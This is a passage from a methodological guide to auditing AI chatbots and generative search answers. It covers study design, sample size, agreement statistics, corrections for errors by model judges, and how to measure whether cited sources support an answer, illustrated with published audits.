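An evaluator can type questions into the public product or use a program to send them through the company's API (application programming interface). Using the API is much faster and lets the evaluator choose a model and its settings, but the answers may differ from those the public sees.

Full Fact used APIs in its trial, and two of the companies objected. OpenAI said that this was not the ordinary ChatGPT experience, and that sending links to social media posts instead of the underlying images mattered. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date, and reported that its Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims in a retest. The objection to using APIs seems fair, though Full Fact replied that it couldn't tell which versions people were using. The retest is weak evidence because Google ran it after Full Fact got in touch, when the fact checks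 were probably already online and Gemini could find them.

Sometimes the API is the only practical choice. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, wrote 573 questions and asked each in 22 ways, making 12,606 prompts in all. They put these to 12 models, most of them daily, from 23 July to 12 November 2024. They acknowledged that consumer chatbots would have been more representative, but the usage limits were too low for so many questions. The researchers would also have needed new accounts every day to stop earlier chats from affecting later answers. Even with APIs, the study cost about $33,000, on top of $11,300 in free credits.

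The product's exact name matters as well. Which? warns readers in *Can you trust AI?* that Google's AI Overviews and its Gemini chatbot do not perform the same on questions that both answer, even though they scored 70% and 69% in the Which? test.

An evaluator who wants to measure what the public gets should leave web search on its default setting and record whether each answer used it. Measuring what search contributes requires running the same model with and without it, as Cen and colleagues did with three models. They also cut off every answer after 128 tokens (words or parts of words) to save money. Many of the answers from models with search restated the question and hit the limit before answering it, which made them look more alike from one day to the next than they really were.

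Location affects both the search results and the correct answer. When Cen and colleagues collected ordinary Google results for comparison, they picked one of five US states at random for each question each day. This prevents a single place from dominating, but results may then differ between Monday and Tuesday because the location changed from Florida to California. A study of change over time would do better to ask from the same places every day.

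The evaluator also has to decide whether to collect answers while signed in to an account. Signed-out results are easier for others to reproduce, but many real users are signed in to products that store their history. For comparing signed-in and signed-out answers, or two products, it is best to alternate between them on the same days.

The evaluator should save the full text of each answer, its links, a screenshot and the time, and immediately download every cited page. Pages can change, and without a copy, a later reader who finds that a page doesn't support a claim can't tell whether it ever did. The evaluator should also record refusals, technical failures and queries that produce no generated answer. Cen and colleagues retried failed requests up to three times, or five for models with search tools. Retrying is reasonable, but dropping the remaining failures without reporting them may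 remove the hardest questions.

### When the product changes during the study

States United, a non-profit group, began its main round of testing in late January 2026, with questions about Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania. At that point, Google's responses averaged 224.5 words. On or around 2 February, Google began replacing many of its election summaries with a nine-word sentence and a list of links. The summaries returned on a few later dates and then disappeared again. Spot checks suggested that Google still showed summaries for other topics.

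The change prevented States United from finding out whether an account with a history of browsing election-sceptic material would get different answers from those given to a signed-out browser. The researchers collected all 79 of the account's responses on or after 2 February, and every one was a list of links, so they can't say what the account would have received before the change. If they had alternated between the account and the signed-out browser from the first day, they would have had at least a few summaries from each.

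Some of the headline figures also became hard to interpret. A list of links contains almost no claims, so Google's 0% error rate includes responses that had little chance of containing an error. In the earlier round, 6.9% of Google's responses and 8.2% of ChatGPT's contained errors, but that round used three questions in six states, so the two rounds can't be compared directly to measure improvement.

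The share of Google's responses that mentioned an official state election site fell from 55.6% to zero, even though the link lists in the signed-out browser contained an average of 1.6 links to state government sites. States United did not count these links as mentions because it reasons that a bare list cannot recommend a site. That is defensible, but an evaluator who counted links might have reported a much smaller fall, or none.

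States United asked Google AI why the format had changed. The reply mentioned accuracy, publishers' concerns and making AI search easier to monetize, and States United treats this as an admission by Google. The reply is weak evidence of Google's reasons, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation without any information about the decision.

Control questions help to detect such changes. Cen and colleagues included questions whose answers should not depend on the news, and each week they asked 32 questions unrelated to the election. They saw sudden, lasting shifts on three dates. The 2 October shift matched a known update to GPT-4o, but they found no clear cause for the shifts on 3 and 24 September. Several Claude and GPT models shifted together on 3 September. When competitors' products change on the same day, the evaluator's own software is worth checking too.

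### Why one answer per question is not enough

Answers vary even when nobody has updated the product. Cen and colleagues set their models' temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, and most of the models had no web access. The answers still varied from day to day, for reasons the researchers could not identify. They measured the distance between each answer's embedding and the average embedding for that question, which picks up changes in wording as well as substance. One shift was largely a slight change in how Claude 3.5 Sonnet worded its refusal to predict the election. The study is therefore better evidence that answers vary than that their accuracy varies.

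Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from the benchmark that followed its 2026 trial, addresses correctness more directly. The charity asked leading models the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, which produced about 1,540 answers per model. People scored the answers for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the central misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But some answers presented old information as current or gave one UK nation's rules as if they applied everywhere. There were also a handful of clear failures of consistency, and on those questions the result of a one-day test would have depended on the day it was run.

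Asking each question only once is nevertheless common. Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* analysed 300 responses from three chatbots to 100 questions before the 2024 British election, which works out at one response per chatbot per question. ISD collected 400 responses per model from 20 prompts, ten states and two languages, or one for each combination.

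If a system gets a tenth of the questions wrong in a single run, that run cannot show whether it always fails on the same questions or fails on every question a tenth of the time. A user who asks again will get the same bad answer in the first case but will probably get a good one in the second. Kelly and colleagues found that the top five models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeats and closely related questions. Their tasks involved no web search, so the gap may be a different size in generative search.

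### How many questions, and how many repeats

Suppose an evaluator expects about 10% of answers to contain a false claim and wants a margin of error of 3 percentage points, with 95% confidence. Let *p* be the expected rate, *Q* the number of questions and *R* the number of times the evaluator asks each one. Let ρ be the share of the variation that comes from some questions being harder than others, as opposed to chance differences between runs. If the questions are a random sample and the runs are independent, the margin is approximately:

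1.96 × √[ *p*(1 − *p*)/*Q* × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/*R*) ]

A small pilot can estimate ρ. If 10% of answers are wrong overall, but a second answer is wrong 64% of the time when the first one was, then ρ is (0.64 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10), or 0.6. The table uses that value, and assumes that each question costs £20 to write and research and each answer £2 to collect and judge. (The pilot result and the prices are invented.)

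| Runs per question | Questions needed | Total answers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 385 | 385 | £8,470 |
| 2 | 308 | 616 | £7,392 |
| 3 | 282 | 846 | £7,332 |
| 5 | 262 | 1,310 | £7,860 |
| 10 | 246 | 2,460 | £9,840 |

Two or three runs per question minimize the total cost here. When questions cost almost nothing to obtain, as for an operator with a query log, one run per question is best for estimating the overall rate. The evaluation needs at least 231 questions, however many times each is run. Getting the same precision for each of ten topics takes roughly ten times as many questions.

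On the same assumptions, asking 22 questions once would give a margin of about 12.5 points, and asking them on 70 days would only reduce it to about 9.8. The real reduction would be even smaller, because Cen and colleagues found that answers from different days were highly correlated and sometimes identical. Full Fact's design suits tracking particular questions over time, but its 1,540 answers are not 1,540 independent pieces of evidence about chatbots in general.

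Repeated runs matter much more when a single question is dangerous. If a system gives a harmful answer to a question about overdoses in 5% of runs, the evaluator would need 59 independent runs for a 95% chance of seeing that answer at least once.

A result of zero errors also needs a margin of error, because the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/*n* when *n* independent answers contain no errors. For the 402 responses that States United collected, this upper limit is 0.7%. But those responses came from only about thirty distinct questions. If answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together, the limit for similar questions could be closer to 10%.

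## Using people and models as judges, and correcting their errors

Once an evaluator has saved the answers, people or models have to label them, and models are far quicker. The health audit in *Does the Citation Matter?* used HallOumi, an open-source classifier that checks statements against source documents. HallOumi checked thousands of statements from Google's AI Overviews in a week on one consumer graphics card.

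Even a well-funded programme struggles to use human judges on that scale. Trained assessors from NIST, the American standards agency that runs TREC, checked whether cited passages supported the sentences in 45 sets of answers submitted to TREC's 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) reports that the budget covered only 36 topics and the first passage cited for each sentence, which still required almost 11,000 judgements.

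Lay users can say whether an answer was clear or insulting, but few of them check its sources, so their satisfaction is weak evidence that the answer is true. Crowd workers, who are paid to do small tasks online, can follow written instructions but usually lack specialist knowledge.

Domain experts notice dangers that other people miss. Tabassum, Dandekar and colleagues (2026), in *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe*, studied advice for people being stalked or monitored through their devices. Under their rules, developed with social-work researchers, "block him immediately" is damaging if the answer ignores the risk of escalation. Someone who knew only about phones might well mark that advice correct. Of 250 chatbot responses, 19.6% contained damaging guidance.

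Experts also disagree with each other. In a validation exercise for the health audit, GPT-4.1 matched physicians' grades slightly better than the physicians matched one another's (0.707 versus 0.681 on a scale from 0 to 1). The grades covered general criteria, so the result doesn't show that the model would detect an unusual drug interaction.

| Judge | Cost and practical scale | What it tends to miss |
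|---|---|---|
| Lay users | Cheap if they already use the product; potentially millions | Plausible false claims, and faults visible only in the sources |
| Crowd workers | A modest fee per item; thousands of items | Specialist errors, and details in long passages |
| Domain experts | The highest fee per item; usually hundreds of items | Problems outside their field, and missing support for claims they already know to be true |
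| Model judges | Very little per item; tens of thousands or more | Unsupported details within a mostly supported sentence, and dangers that depend on the reader's situation |

### Cohen's kappa

To find out whether a model judge is any good, evaluators usually compare its labels with human ones. Two coders in the health audit checked 100 statements that HallOumi had also judged:

| | HallOumi: supported | HallOumi: not supported | Total |
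|---|---|---|---|
| Coders: supported | 51 | 16 | 67 |
| Coders: not supported | 3 | 30 | 33 |
| Total | 54 | 46 | 100 |

HallOumi and the coders agreed on 81 statements, but some of that agreement could be luck. If both had assigned their labels at random while keeping the same totals, they would have agreed on "supported" 36.2% of the time (0.67 × 0.54) and on "not supported" 15.2% of the time (0.33 × 0.46), or 51.4% altogether. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the judges achieved:

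kappa = (0.81 − 0.514) / (1 − 0.514) = 0.61

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would produce, and a negative value is worse than chance. In the audit, a kappa of 0.61 counts as "substantial" agreement. Kappa doesn't measure the direction of the errors. HallOumi was stricter than the coders in 16 of the 19 disagreements, so its raw results make AI Overviews look worse than the coders' judgments would.

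Kappa can also be very low when raw agreement is high. Tabassum and colleagues had two researchers check 40 posts to see whether a model had extracted real requests for help. Kappa was −0.04, even though 90% of the posts met the criterion. Tabassum and colleagues attribute the low kappa to the imbalance between passes and failures. Gwet's AC1, a statistic less sensitive to this imbalance, was 0.83.

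Only one pattern of labels fits those two figures. The researchers agreed that 34 posts were fine, one of them flagged five others, the other flagged one, and they never flagged the same post. When most cases are fine and the aim is to find the exceptions, a kappa near zero is a useful warning that the raters disagree about which cases are exceptions, and a high AC1 can hide that disagreement. It's best to publish the table of counts so that readers can calculate either statistic.

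### How well models agree with people about search results

In the 2024 TREC study, assessors and GPT-4o labeled sentences as having full, partial or no support. When the assessors worked from scratch, they and GPT-4o chose the same label 56% of the time (kappa about 0.33). GPT-4o was more lenient, labeling 18% of sentences "no support" compared with the assessors' 35%. If the assessors' labels are treated as correct, GPT-4o identified only about 40% of the sentences with no support (its sensitivity) and wrongly gave that label to about 7% of the others (a specificity of about 93%).

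But the assessors were not always correct. Thakur and colleagues had another person re-judge 537 of the disagreements without relying on either label. This person agreed with GPT-4o about half the time and with the original assessor about a third of the time. One assessor had accepted a claim about Taylor Swift and Harry Styles that the cited passage didn't support, perhaps from memory. Others overlooked support in the middle or at the end of a passage. GPT-4o sometimes ignored the end of a sentence, or gave partial credit to a passage that was only on a similar theme. This was one person's opinion, and GPT-4o is now an old model, but these errors show that human labels need checking too.

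The following year's track used longer questions and a newer judge, GPT-OSS 120B. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* that this judge ranked the competing systems much as the human assessors did. However, it gave nearly all of them higher support scores, and it raised some scores much more than others. For example, the assessors gave gpt41 0.57 and hltcoe-gpt5.searcher 0.41, but the model judge reversed their order, giving them 0.63 and 0.68.

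Models did worse when they had to grade individual documents for relevance. Upadhyay and colleagues compared 36 sets of automatic and manual labels with the assessors' grades, and the best set matched them only 34% of the time on a five-point scale, with a kappa of 0.21. *TRUE* (2025) reports kappas of roughly 0.20 to 0.45 for its method. For comparison, two people can exceed 0.5 when they only have to decide whether a document is relevant (Arabzadeh and Clarke, 2025, *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods*).

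Researchers measure agreement about the order of systems with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. With ten systems, a tau of 0.9 means that about two of the 45 pairs are in a different order. The studies that Arabzadeh and Clarke review mostly found values between 0.86 and 0.94. Tau can be high when kappa is low because scattered errors average out over many documents, and because leniency that raises every score equally leaves the order unchanged. Such leniency still distorts the measured harm rate, so a judge that ranks systems well may be badly wrong about how often they fail.

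Model judges can be stricter than human annotators. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that one annotator accepted, apparently because it applied the rule against overstatement more strictly. Three model judges agreed with that annotator on 80% to 90% of claims. They agreed with a second annotator, who labelled different claims, on 90% to 95%, so using only the second annotator would have made the judges look more reliable.

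### Can models replace human assessors?

Those who favour replacing human judges with models can point out that some model judges already agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. When Voorhees scored the same search systems with two independent sets of human labels, the two rankings had a tau of 0.90. Microsoft's Bing has replaced human annotators with models for some of its relevance labels. Models can also fill gaps in old test collections by labelling documents that no assessor has seen. The re-judging by Thakur and colleagues suggests that some apparent model errors are really human errors.

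*Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) made an early version of the opposing case. It sets out a spectrum of ways for people and machines to share the work and warns of problems specific to language models. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024) rejects the practice outright in its title. A preliminary analysis of the 2024 TREC data seemed to imply that models could replace human judges, but *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) argues that this claim "does not withstand scrutiny". It also warns that the field might accept the claim because the analysts were so prominent.

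Arabzadeh and Clarke cite experiments in which adding the query's words to a document, or just a statement that it was relevant, could cause a model judge to label it relevant. Other researchers found that model judges can favour search systems that use language models. A new system also loses marks when it is right and the judge is wrong, and no rank correlation on existing systems can reveal this problem.

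Much of this dispute is about ranking search engines, and there the supporters have a fairly strong case. The opponents seem to me more persuasive about measuring harm, because a rate depends on the judge's average error as well as its ordering, and only an outside standard can reveal that error.

Dividing the work between models and people is a sensible compromise, and *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) describes research on leaving confident cases to the model and sending doubtful ones to people. However, people should not see the model's verdict before giving their own. Exact agreement was 72% when the TREC assessors could see GPT-4o's label and 56% when they could not. The topics differed between the two conditions, so seeing the label may not explain the whole difference, but labels collected this way are likely to make the model seem a better judge than it is.

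### The Rogan-Gladen correction

An evaluator who knows how often a judge errs can correct the rate it reports. Rogan and Gladen published the standard method in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for model judges.

Let *p* be the true share of statements that their sources support. The judge passes some of these correctly, at a rate equal to its sensitivity. It also wrongly passes some unsupported statements, at a rate of 1 − specificity. The share it passes in total is therefore:

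observed = sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)

Collecting the terms that contain *p* gives:

observed = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × *p* + (1 − specificity)

and solving for *p* gives the correction:

*p* = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the health audit, HallOumi passed 47.1% of 12,175 statements. Its sensitivity on the checked sample was 51/67, or 76.1%, and its specificity was 30/33, or 90.9%. So:

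*p* = (0.471 + 0.909 − 1) / (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) = 0.380 / 0.670 = 56.7%

The correction can be checked by working forwards from the corrected figure of 56.7%. Of 1,000 statements, 567 would be supported, and HallOumi would pass about 432 of them. It would also pass about 39 of the 433 unsupported statements, for a total of about 471. The audit gives a 95% interval of 45.3% to 68.6% for the corrected figure.

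### Adding the average difference

A simpler correction uses the same 100 statements. The coders judged 67% of them supported and HallOumi judged 54% supported, so HallOumi's figure was 13 points too low. Adding 13 points to 47.1% gives 60.1%. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares it with Rogan-Gladen.

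The two estimates differ because HallOumi passed 54% of the checked sample but only 47.1% of the full set, and the methods adjust differently for that 6.9-point gap. Both in effect start from the coders' 67%. The average-difference method subtracts 6.9 points. Rogan-Gladen subtracts 10.3 because an imperfect judge understates real differences. If the true rate of support fell by 10.3 points, HallOumi's pass rate would fall by only 10.3 × 0.67, or 6.9 points.

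Chen and colleagues also discuss a tuned version that subtracts whatever fraction of the gap minimizes the statistical error. With these data that fraction is about 0.60, so the tuned version subtracts 4.1 points.

| Method | Estimated share supported | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| HallOumi's labels alone | 47.1% | 46.1% to 48.2% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 56.7% | 45.3% to 68.6% |
| Average difference | 60.1% | 51.9% to 68.3% |
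| Tuned difference | 62.9% | 55.7% to 70.0% |
| The 100 human labels alone | 67.0% | 57.8% to 76.2% |

(The first two intervals are the audit's. The others come from standard formulas that treat statements as independent.)

The average-difference method assumes that HallOumi's average error is the same in the sample as in the full set. With random sampling, the two differ only by chance, whatever causes the errors. Chance could easily explain a 6.9-point gap in a sample of 100. Rogan-Gladen instead assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same in the sample and the full set. If they are, the average error changes with the share of supported statements, from 13 points when 67% are supported to 9.6 points when 56.7% are.

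If the checked statements are a random sample, the tuned method is the best choice because it has the smallest error. If the sample contains too many supported statements, Rogan-Gladen is safer. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) tested this by changing the mix in the checked sample. Rogan-Gladen's average bias stayed below one percentage point, while the paper's own method, which is usually more precise, was off by as much as 14 points. The health audit describes its 100 statements only as a "subset", so its choice of Rogan-Gladen is reasonable.

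All these methods treat the human labels as correct. The audit's two coders judged separate sets of 60 and 40 statements, so nobody can tell how often they would have disagreed.

### The human sample sets the precision

HallOumi's interval is only about two points wide and excludes every other estimate in the table. It includes the small uncertainty about what judgments HallOumi would give, but not the uncertainty about whether those judgments are correct.

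Chen and colleagues give a formula for the average-difference method that separates the two. The first part of the variance depends on the number of machine labels, and the second on the number of human ones:

0.471 × 0.529 / 12,175 + (0.19 − 0.13²) / 100 = 0.00002 + 0.00173

Here 0.19 is the share of checked statements on which HallOumi and the coders disagreed, and 0.13 is the average difference. The human sample accounts for about 99% of the variance, so labelling a million more statements with HallOumi would hardly narrow the interval. Checking 400 statements by hand instead of 100 would roughly halve its width.

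The machine labels help a little. With the tuned method, they reduce the margin of error from 9.2 points to 7.2, about as much as checking another 65 statements by hand would. A more accurate judge would reduce it further. Machine labels are also useful for finding faults to investigate.

Statements from the same answer tend to share faults, so a proper interval has to account for clustering. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares human and AI reviews of scientific papers, does this by resampling whole papers with replacement 10,000 times. For each resample, it also redraws the judge's sensitivity and specificity to reflect the small human sample, then applies the Rogan-Gladen correction. An evaluator of generative search could resample whole answers in the same way.

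### When correction makes things worse

The Rogan-Gladen correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, a quantity known as Youden's J. HallOumi's J is 0.67, so errors in the inputs grow by about half. With a J of 0.1, they would grow tenfold. A judge that guesses at random has a J of zero, so the correction can't be computed.

Too few human labels can be just as damaging. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checked whether items recommended by language models existed in a catalogue. For the film catalogue, specificity was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

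Rare harms are especially difficult. Suppose 1% of answers are dangerous, and a judge flags 90% of those and 2.5% of the rest. It will flag about 3.4% of all answers, mostly by mistake. If the evaluator thinks the specificity is 98% rather than 97.5%, the corrected rate will be 1.6% instead of 1%. Measuring a specificity of about 98% to within half a point takes around 3,000 harmless answers. (The rates are invented.)

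Evaluators can usually work more efficiently by checking a random sample of the flagged answers and a separate random sample of the others. They then multiply each group's share of all answers by the proportion of its sample that people find dangerous, and add the results. The raw sensitivity and specificity from these samples should not go into the Rogan-Gladen formula, because choosing answers by the judge's verdict distorts both. The unflagged sample still needs to be large, since a few missed cases in it can represent many dangerous answers.

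*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that measuring a judge's errors once and applying the same correction to every system can reverse the result of a comparison. On a set of biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.09 for Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5's, and the shared correction favoured the wrong model with high confidence. The TREC results suggest that this could happen in generative search too, because the model judge raised gpt41's score by 6 points and its rival's by 27. Evaluators therefore need human-checked answers from each system, at least until they have shown that the judge's error rates are the same for each.

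### When the judge and the system share a model

A judge built on the same model as the system it evaluates may score its own style higher or share the system's factual errors. *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2026) used Qwen3.6-Plus to judge ten models, including Qwen3.6-Plus itself. As a check, two models from other companies re-judged all 16,800 answers. They produced the same ranking, and the comparison showed no significant self-preference.

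*RECOM* (2026) avoids the problem by choosing judges that share no lineage with the models it tests. This is sensible, but models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. In the re-judged TREC disagreements, Meta's Llama 3.1 agreed with GPT-4o much more than with the original assessors. Some of that agreement may be because both models were right, but a second model's judgments cannot establish whether they were.

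Human labels can help show whether a judge favours models from its own company. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* used a judge from the same company as one of the four models it tested. Compared with human labels, the judge's average error was −0.041 for that company's model and −0.039 for the others, so there was no sign of favouritism. The judge also never saw which model had produced an item. However, the labelling form showed the judge's verdict, which the paper acknowledges may have biased the human labels towards it.

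### The people who read the worst answers

An annotator checking for toxic output may spend hours reading slurs, threats and descriptions of abuse. A model judge can reduce how much people have to read, but correcting its errors requires human labels for some of the answers it flags, and those answers are likely to be the most distressing. Evaluators should therefore work out, before labeling starts, how many labels they need, and not ask people to read more than that.

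Annotators should know what the material contains before they agree to the work, and be able to skip an answer or stop without losing pay. Short sessions and mixing in harmless answers help limit exposure, and the evaluator also needs harmless answers to measure specificity. The evaluator should record every skipped answer, because if people skip the worst ones, the labelled sample will look milder than the system's real output.

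The burden of reading toxic output may be greatest for members of the groups it attacks, whose judgement is often the most valuable. Some of this reading is hard to automate. Tabassum and colleagues had three people, two of them with social-work backgrounds, read all 250 chatbot responses to questions from victims of stalking and abuse. They chose not to automate the labels for empathy, victim-blaming and the risk of escalation, because these depend on subtle details of the victim's situation.

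## Checking whether sources support the answer

To check whether sources support an answer, the evaluator first splits the answer into atomic claims, each a single factual assertion that makes sense by itself. The evaluator then fetches the cited pages, matches each claim to its citations, labels whether they support it, and combines the labels into a rate. This rate measures how much of the answer the sources support, which can differ from how much of it is true.

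### From an answer to a set of labels

Xu and colleagues audited Google's AI Overviews in spring 2026, using a language model to split each overview into claims. They instructed the model to put one fact in each claim, replace pronouns with names, drop headings and duplicates, and keep attributions. If an overview reports that John Smith said a law would take effect in July, the claim has to mention Smith, because a page could show that he said it without showing that the law would take effect then. A short overview about the 2026 NFL draft became 13 claims.

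The prompt also tells the model to leave out advice and instructions to the reader. This keeps vague recommendations out of the count, but evaluators looking for harm shouldn't copy it, because they need to catch invented doses in instructions such as "Mix 30 ml with 5 litres of water".

Next, the evaluator downloads each cited page and extracts the readable text. Xu and colleagues strip out menus and footers, retry failed pages in a visible browser window, and convert PDFs. Recording why a page is missing is useful, since a paywall, a deleted page and an address that never existed mean different things.

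Audits differ most in how they match claims to citations. Some accept only the citations in the same sentence. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, so a page will sometimes be checked against sentences it was never meant to support. Xu and colleagues check each claim against every page cited in the overview. This rule is lenient, because a claim passes if any cited page supports it, even when the link beside the claim is useless.

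Labels can record only whether a source supports a claim, or they can also distinguish partial support, contradiction and cases where the source doesn't address the claim. Contradiction should have its own label, because a reader who trusts the answer will believe the opposite of what the source says.

### Citation recall and precision

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defined two measures that later audits have adapted. Citation recall is the share of sentences that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the sentence they are attached to. An answer can have high recall but low precision if it adds many irrelevant citations alongside the ones that support each sentence.

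Recall covers every statement about the outside world, even obvious ones such as "The Pope is Catholic", since what is obvious to some readers may not be to others. It excludes statements the system makes about itself and questions it asks the user.

Here is an invented five-sentence answer to the query about a weedy lawn, with letters for the cited pages:

| Sentence | Pages cited | What the pages support |
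|---|---|---|
| Mowing high shades out weed seedlings and helps grass grow deeper roots. | A, B | A supports only the part about shade, B only the part about roots |
| Selective herbicides kill broadleaf weeds but not most grasses. | C | C supports all of it |
| Mix 30 ml of the concentrate with 5 litres of water. | C | C gives no dose |
| Keep children and pets off the grass until the spray dries. | D, E | D supports all of it, E only the part about pets |
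| Grass seed germinates well in early autumn. | None | B says this, but the answer doesn't cite B here |

The first, second and fourth sentences have full support, so recall is 3/5, or 60%. The answer contains six citations. Liu and colleagues count a partly supporting citation only if the sentence's citations fully support it together and none does so alone. A and B therefore both count, but E doesn't, because D fully supports the sentence alone. C is cited twice and counts once. Including D, four of the six citations count, so precision is 4/6, or 67%.

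Other rules score the same answer quite differently. In TREC's 2024 evaluation, Thakur and colleagues gave full support 1 point, partial support 0.5 and no support 0, and checked only the first citation in each sentence. An uncited sentence lowered recall but not precision.

| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Citation recall (2023 definition) | 3 of 5 sentences | 60% |
| Citation precision (2023 definition) | 4 of 6 citations | 67% |
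| TREC weighted recall | (0.5 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 0) / 5 | 50% |
| TREC weighted precision | (0.5 + 1 + 0 + 1) / 4 | 63% |
| Atomic claims, checked against every cited page | 7 of 8 claims | 88% |
| The same, leaving out instructions | 5 of 5 claims | 100% |

The perfect score comes from a rule that never looks at the herbicide dose.

The original figures are now out of date. In February and March 2023, Liu and colleagues put 1,450 queries to each of Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat, and 34 crowdworkers judged the answers. Citation recall averaged 51.5% and citation precision 74.5%. YouChat, which rarely cited anything, had a recall of 11.1%, while the other three averaged 65%.

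Bing Chat had the highest precision, at 89.5%, partly because it copied closely from its sources. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it reproduced passages about biological evolution that its citations supported but that didn't answer the question.

### The audit of Google's AI Overviews

Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending American searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026, each in a browser with no history. Google showed an overview for 13.7% of them, and for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. Overviews appeared for 84.3% of questions beginning with "how" and 47.9% of those beginning with "who".

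The share of searches that produced overviews also varied by topic. It was 3.5% for beauty and fashion and 46.1% for hobbies and leisure. Google says it holds back on sensitive subjects, but while overviews appeared for only 7.5% of politics searches, they appeared for 26.6% of health searches. About half of the searches were about sport and only 278 were about health, so the overall rates are a poor guide to medical searches.

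When the same search trended again on a later day, Google nearly always made the same decision about whether to show an overview. When it showed one on both days, the text was identical in only 0.06% of cases, and the set of cited pages was identical in only 0.24%.

The researchers then used Grok 4.1 Fast, a model from xAI, to extract claims and to check 98,020 of them against the cited pages. It chose among five labels:

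| Label | Meaning | Example from the audit | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page states the claim directly | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for *Sinners* | 84.6% |
| Vague | The pages support it in broader terms | The 2026 Oscars would end at about 10:30 p.m. | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | Cited pages conflict | Dan Levy's film *Good Grief* came out in 2024 | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts it | Artemis II orbits the Moon (the pages describe a flyby) | 2.7% |
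| Omitted | No cited page addresses it | AXS sells tickets for Coachella 2026 | 7.0% |

Xu and colleagues treat the first two labels as consistent with the sources and the other three, which cover 11.0% of claims, as inconsistent. Health had the highest share of consistent claims, at 94.8%, but the health audit described earlier estimated only 57%, using a different judge and different questions. The quality of the cited sites was only weakly related to whether they supported the claims, so steering Google towards more reputable sites probably wouldn't fix the problem.

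Only 48.2% of claims about climate were consistent with the cited page, a far lower share than for any other topic. Most of these claims came from weather searches. Google takes temperatures and forecasts from a live feed, and the numbers had changed by the time the crawler reached the cited page, often hours or days later. The low score is therefore mostly due to how consistency was measured. Claims about school closures had the same problem on a smaller scale.

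### What twenty checked verdicts can guarantee

To check the model's verdicts, Xu and colleagues drew 20 for each of the five labels and had two annotators label the claims again. After settling their few disagreements, the annotators agreed with the model on 19 of the 20 "clear" verdicts, 19 of the 20 "vague" ones, and all 60 others. Weighting these results by how common each label is gives an accuracy of 95.6%.

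Even with a perfect score on 20 verdicts, the judge could plausibly be wrong about as many as 14% of all claims with that label, because the sample is so small.

The "clear" label matters most because it covers 82,933 claims. Any of these that are unsupported are missing from the 11.0%. Xu and colleagues describe the model's two errors as too generous. If the claim wrongly labelled "clear" should have been "vague", it still counts as supported and the 11.0% does not change. If the pages did not support it at all, the best estimate is that 5% of "clear" claims are unsupported.

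| Unsupported claims found among the 20 "clear" verdicts | Best estimate of the overall unsupported share | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 23% |
| One | 15% | 29% |

These limits account only for chance in the choice of the 20 verdicts. Errors in the other direction have much less effect. If 14% of the claims labelled ambiguous, incorrect or omitted were fine, the overall rate would fall only to about 9.5%.

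Checking equal numbers of verdicts for each label is a sensible way to test whether a judge applies every label correctly. To estimate a rate, however, annotators should spend most of their checks on the label that covers most of the claims. If they had checked 400 "clear" verdicts and found no unsupported claim, the upper limit would have been about 12%. A larger sample would also have made it practical to correct the rate for the judge's errors.

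The annotators worked from the pages that the model had matched to each claim, and the model was instructed to match no pages to claims it labelled "omitted". Anyone checking an omission needs to search all the cited pages, because the model won't have listed any support it missed.

### Pages that the evaluator can't read

The audit excluded pages from Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and other social media, about 14% of all citations, because automated crawlers have trouble reading them. A claim supported only by a YouTube video would therefore count as omitted. Xu and colleagues found that 5,658 of the incorrect or omitted claims came from overviews citing at least one such page. If the excluded pages supported all these claims, the unsupported rate would fall from 11.0% to 5.3%.

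That is a little too generous, because if a video supports a claim and another cited page contradicts it, the right label is "ambiguous", which still counts as inconsistent. Removing only the omitted claims gives a lower bound of about 6.7%.

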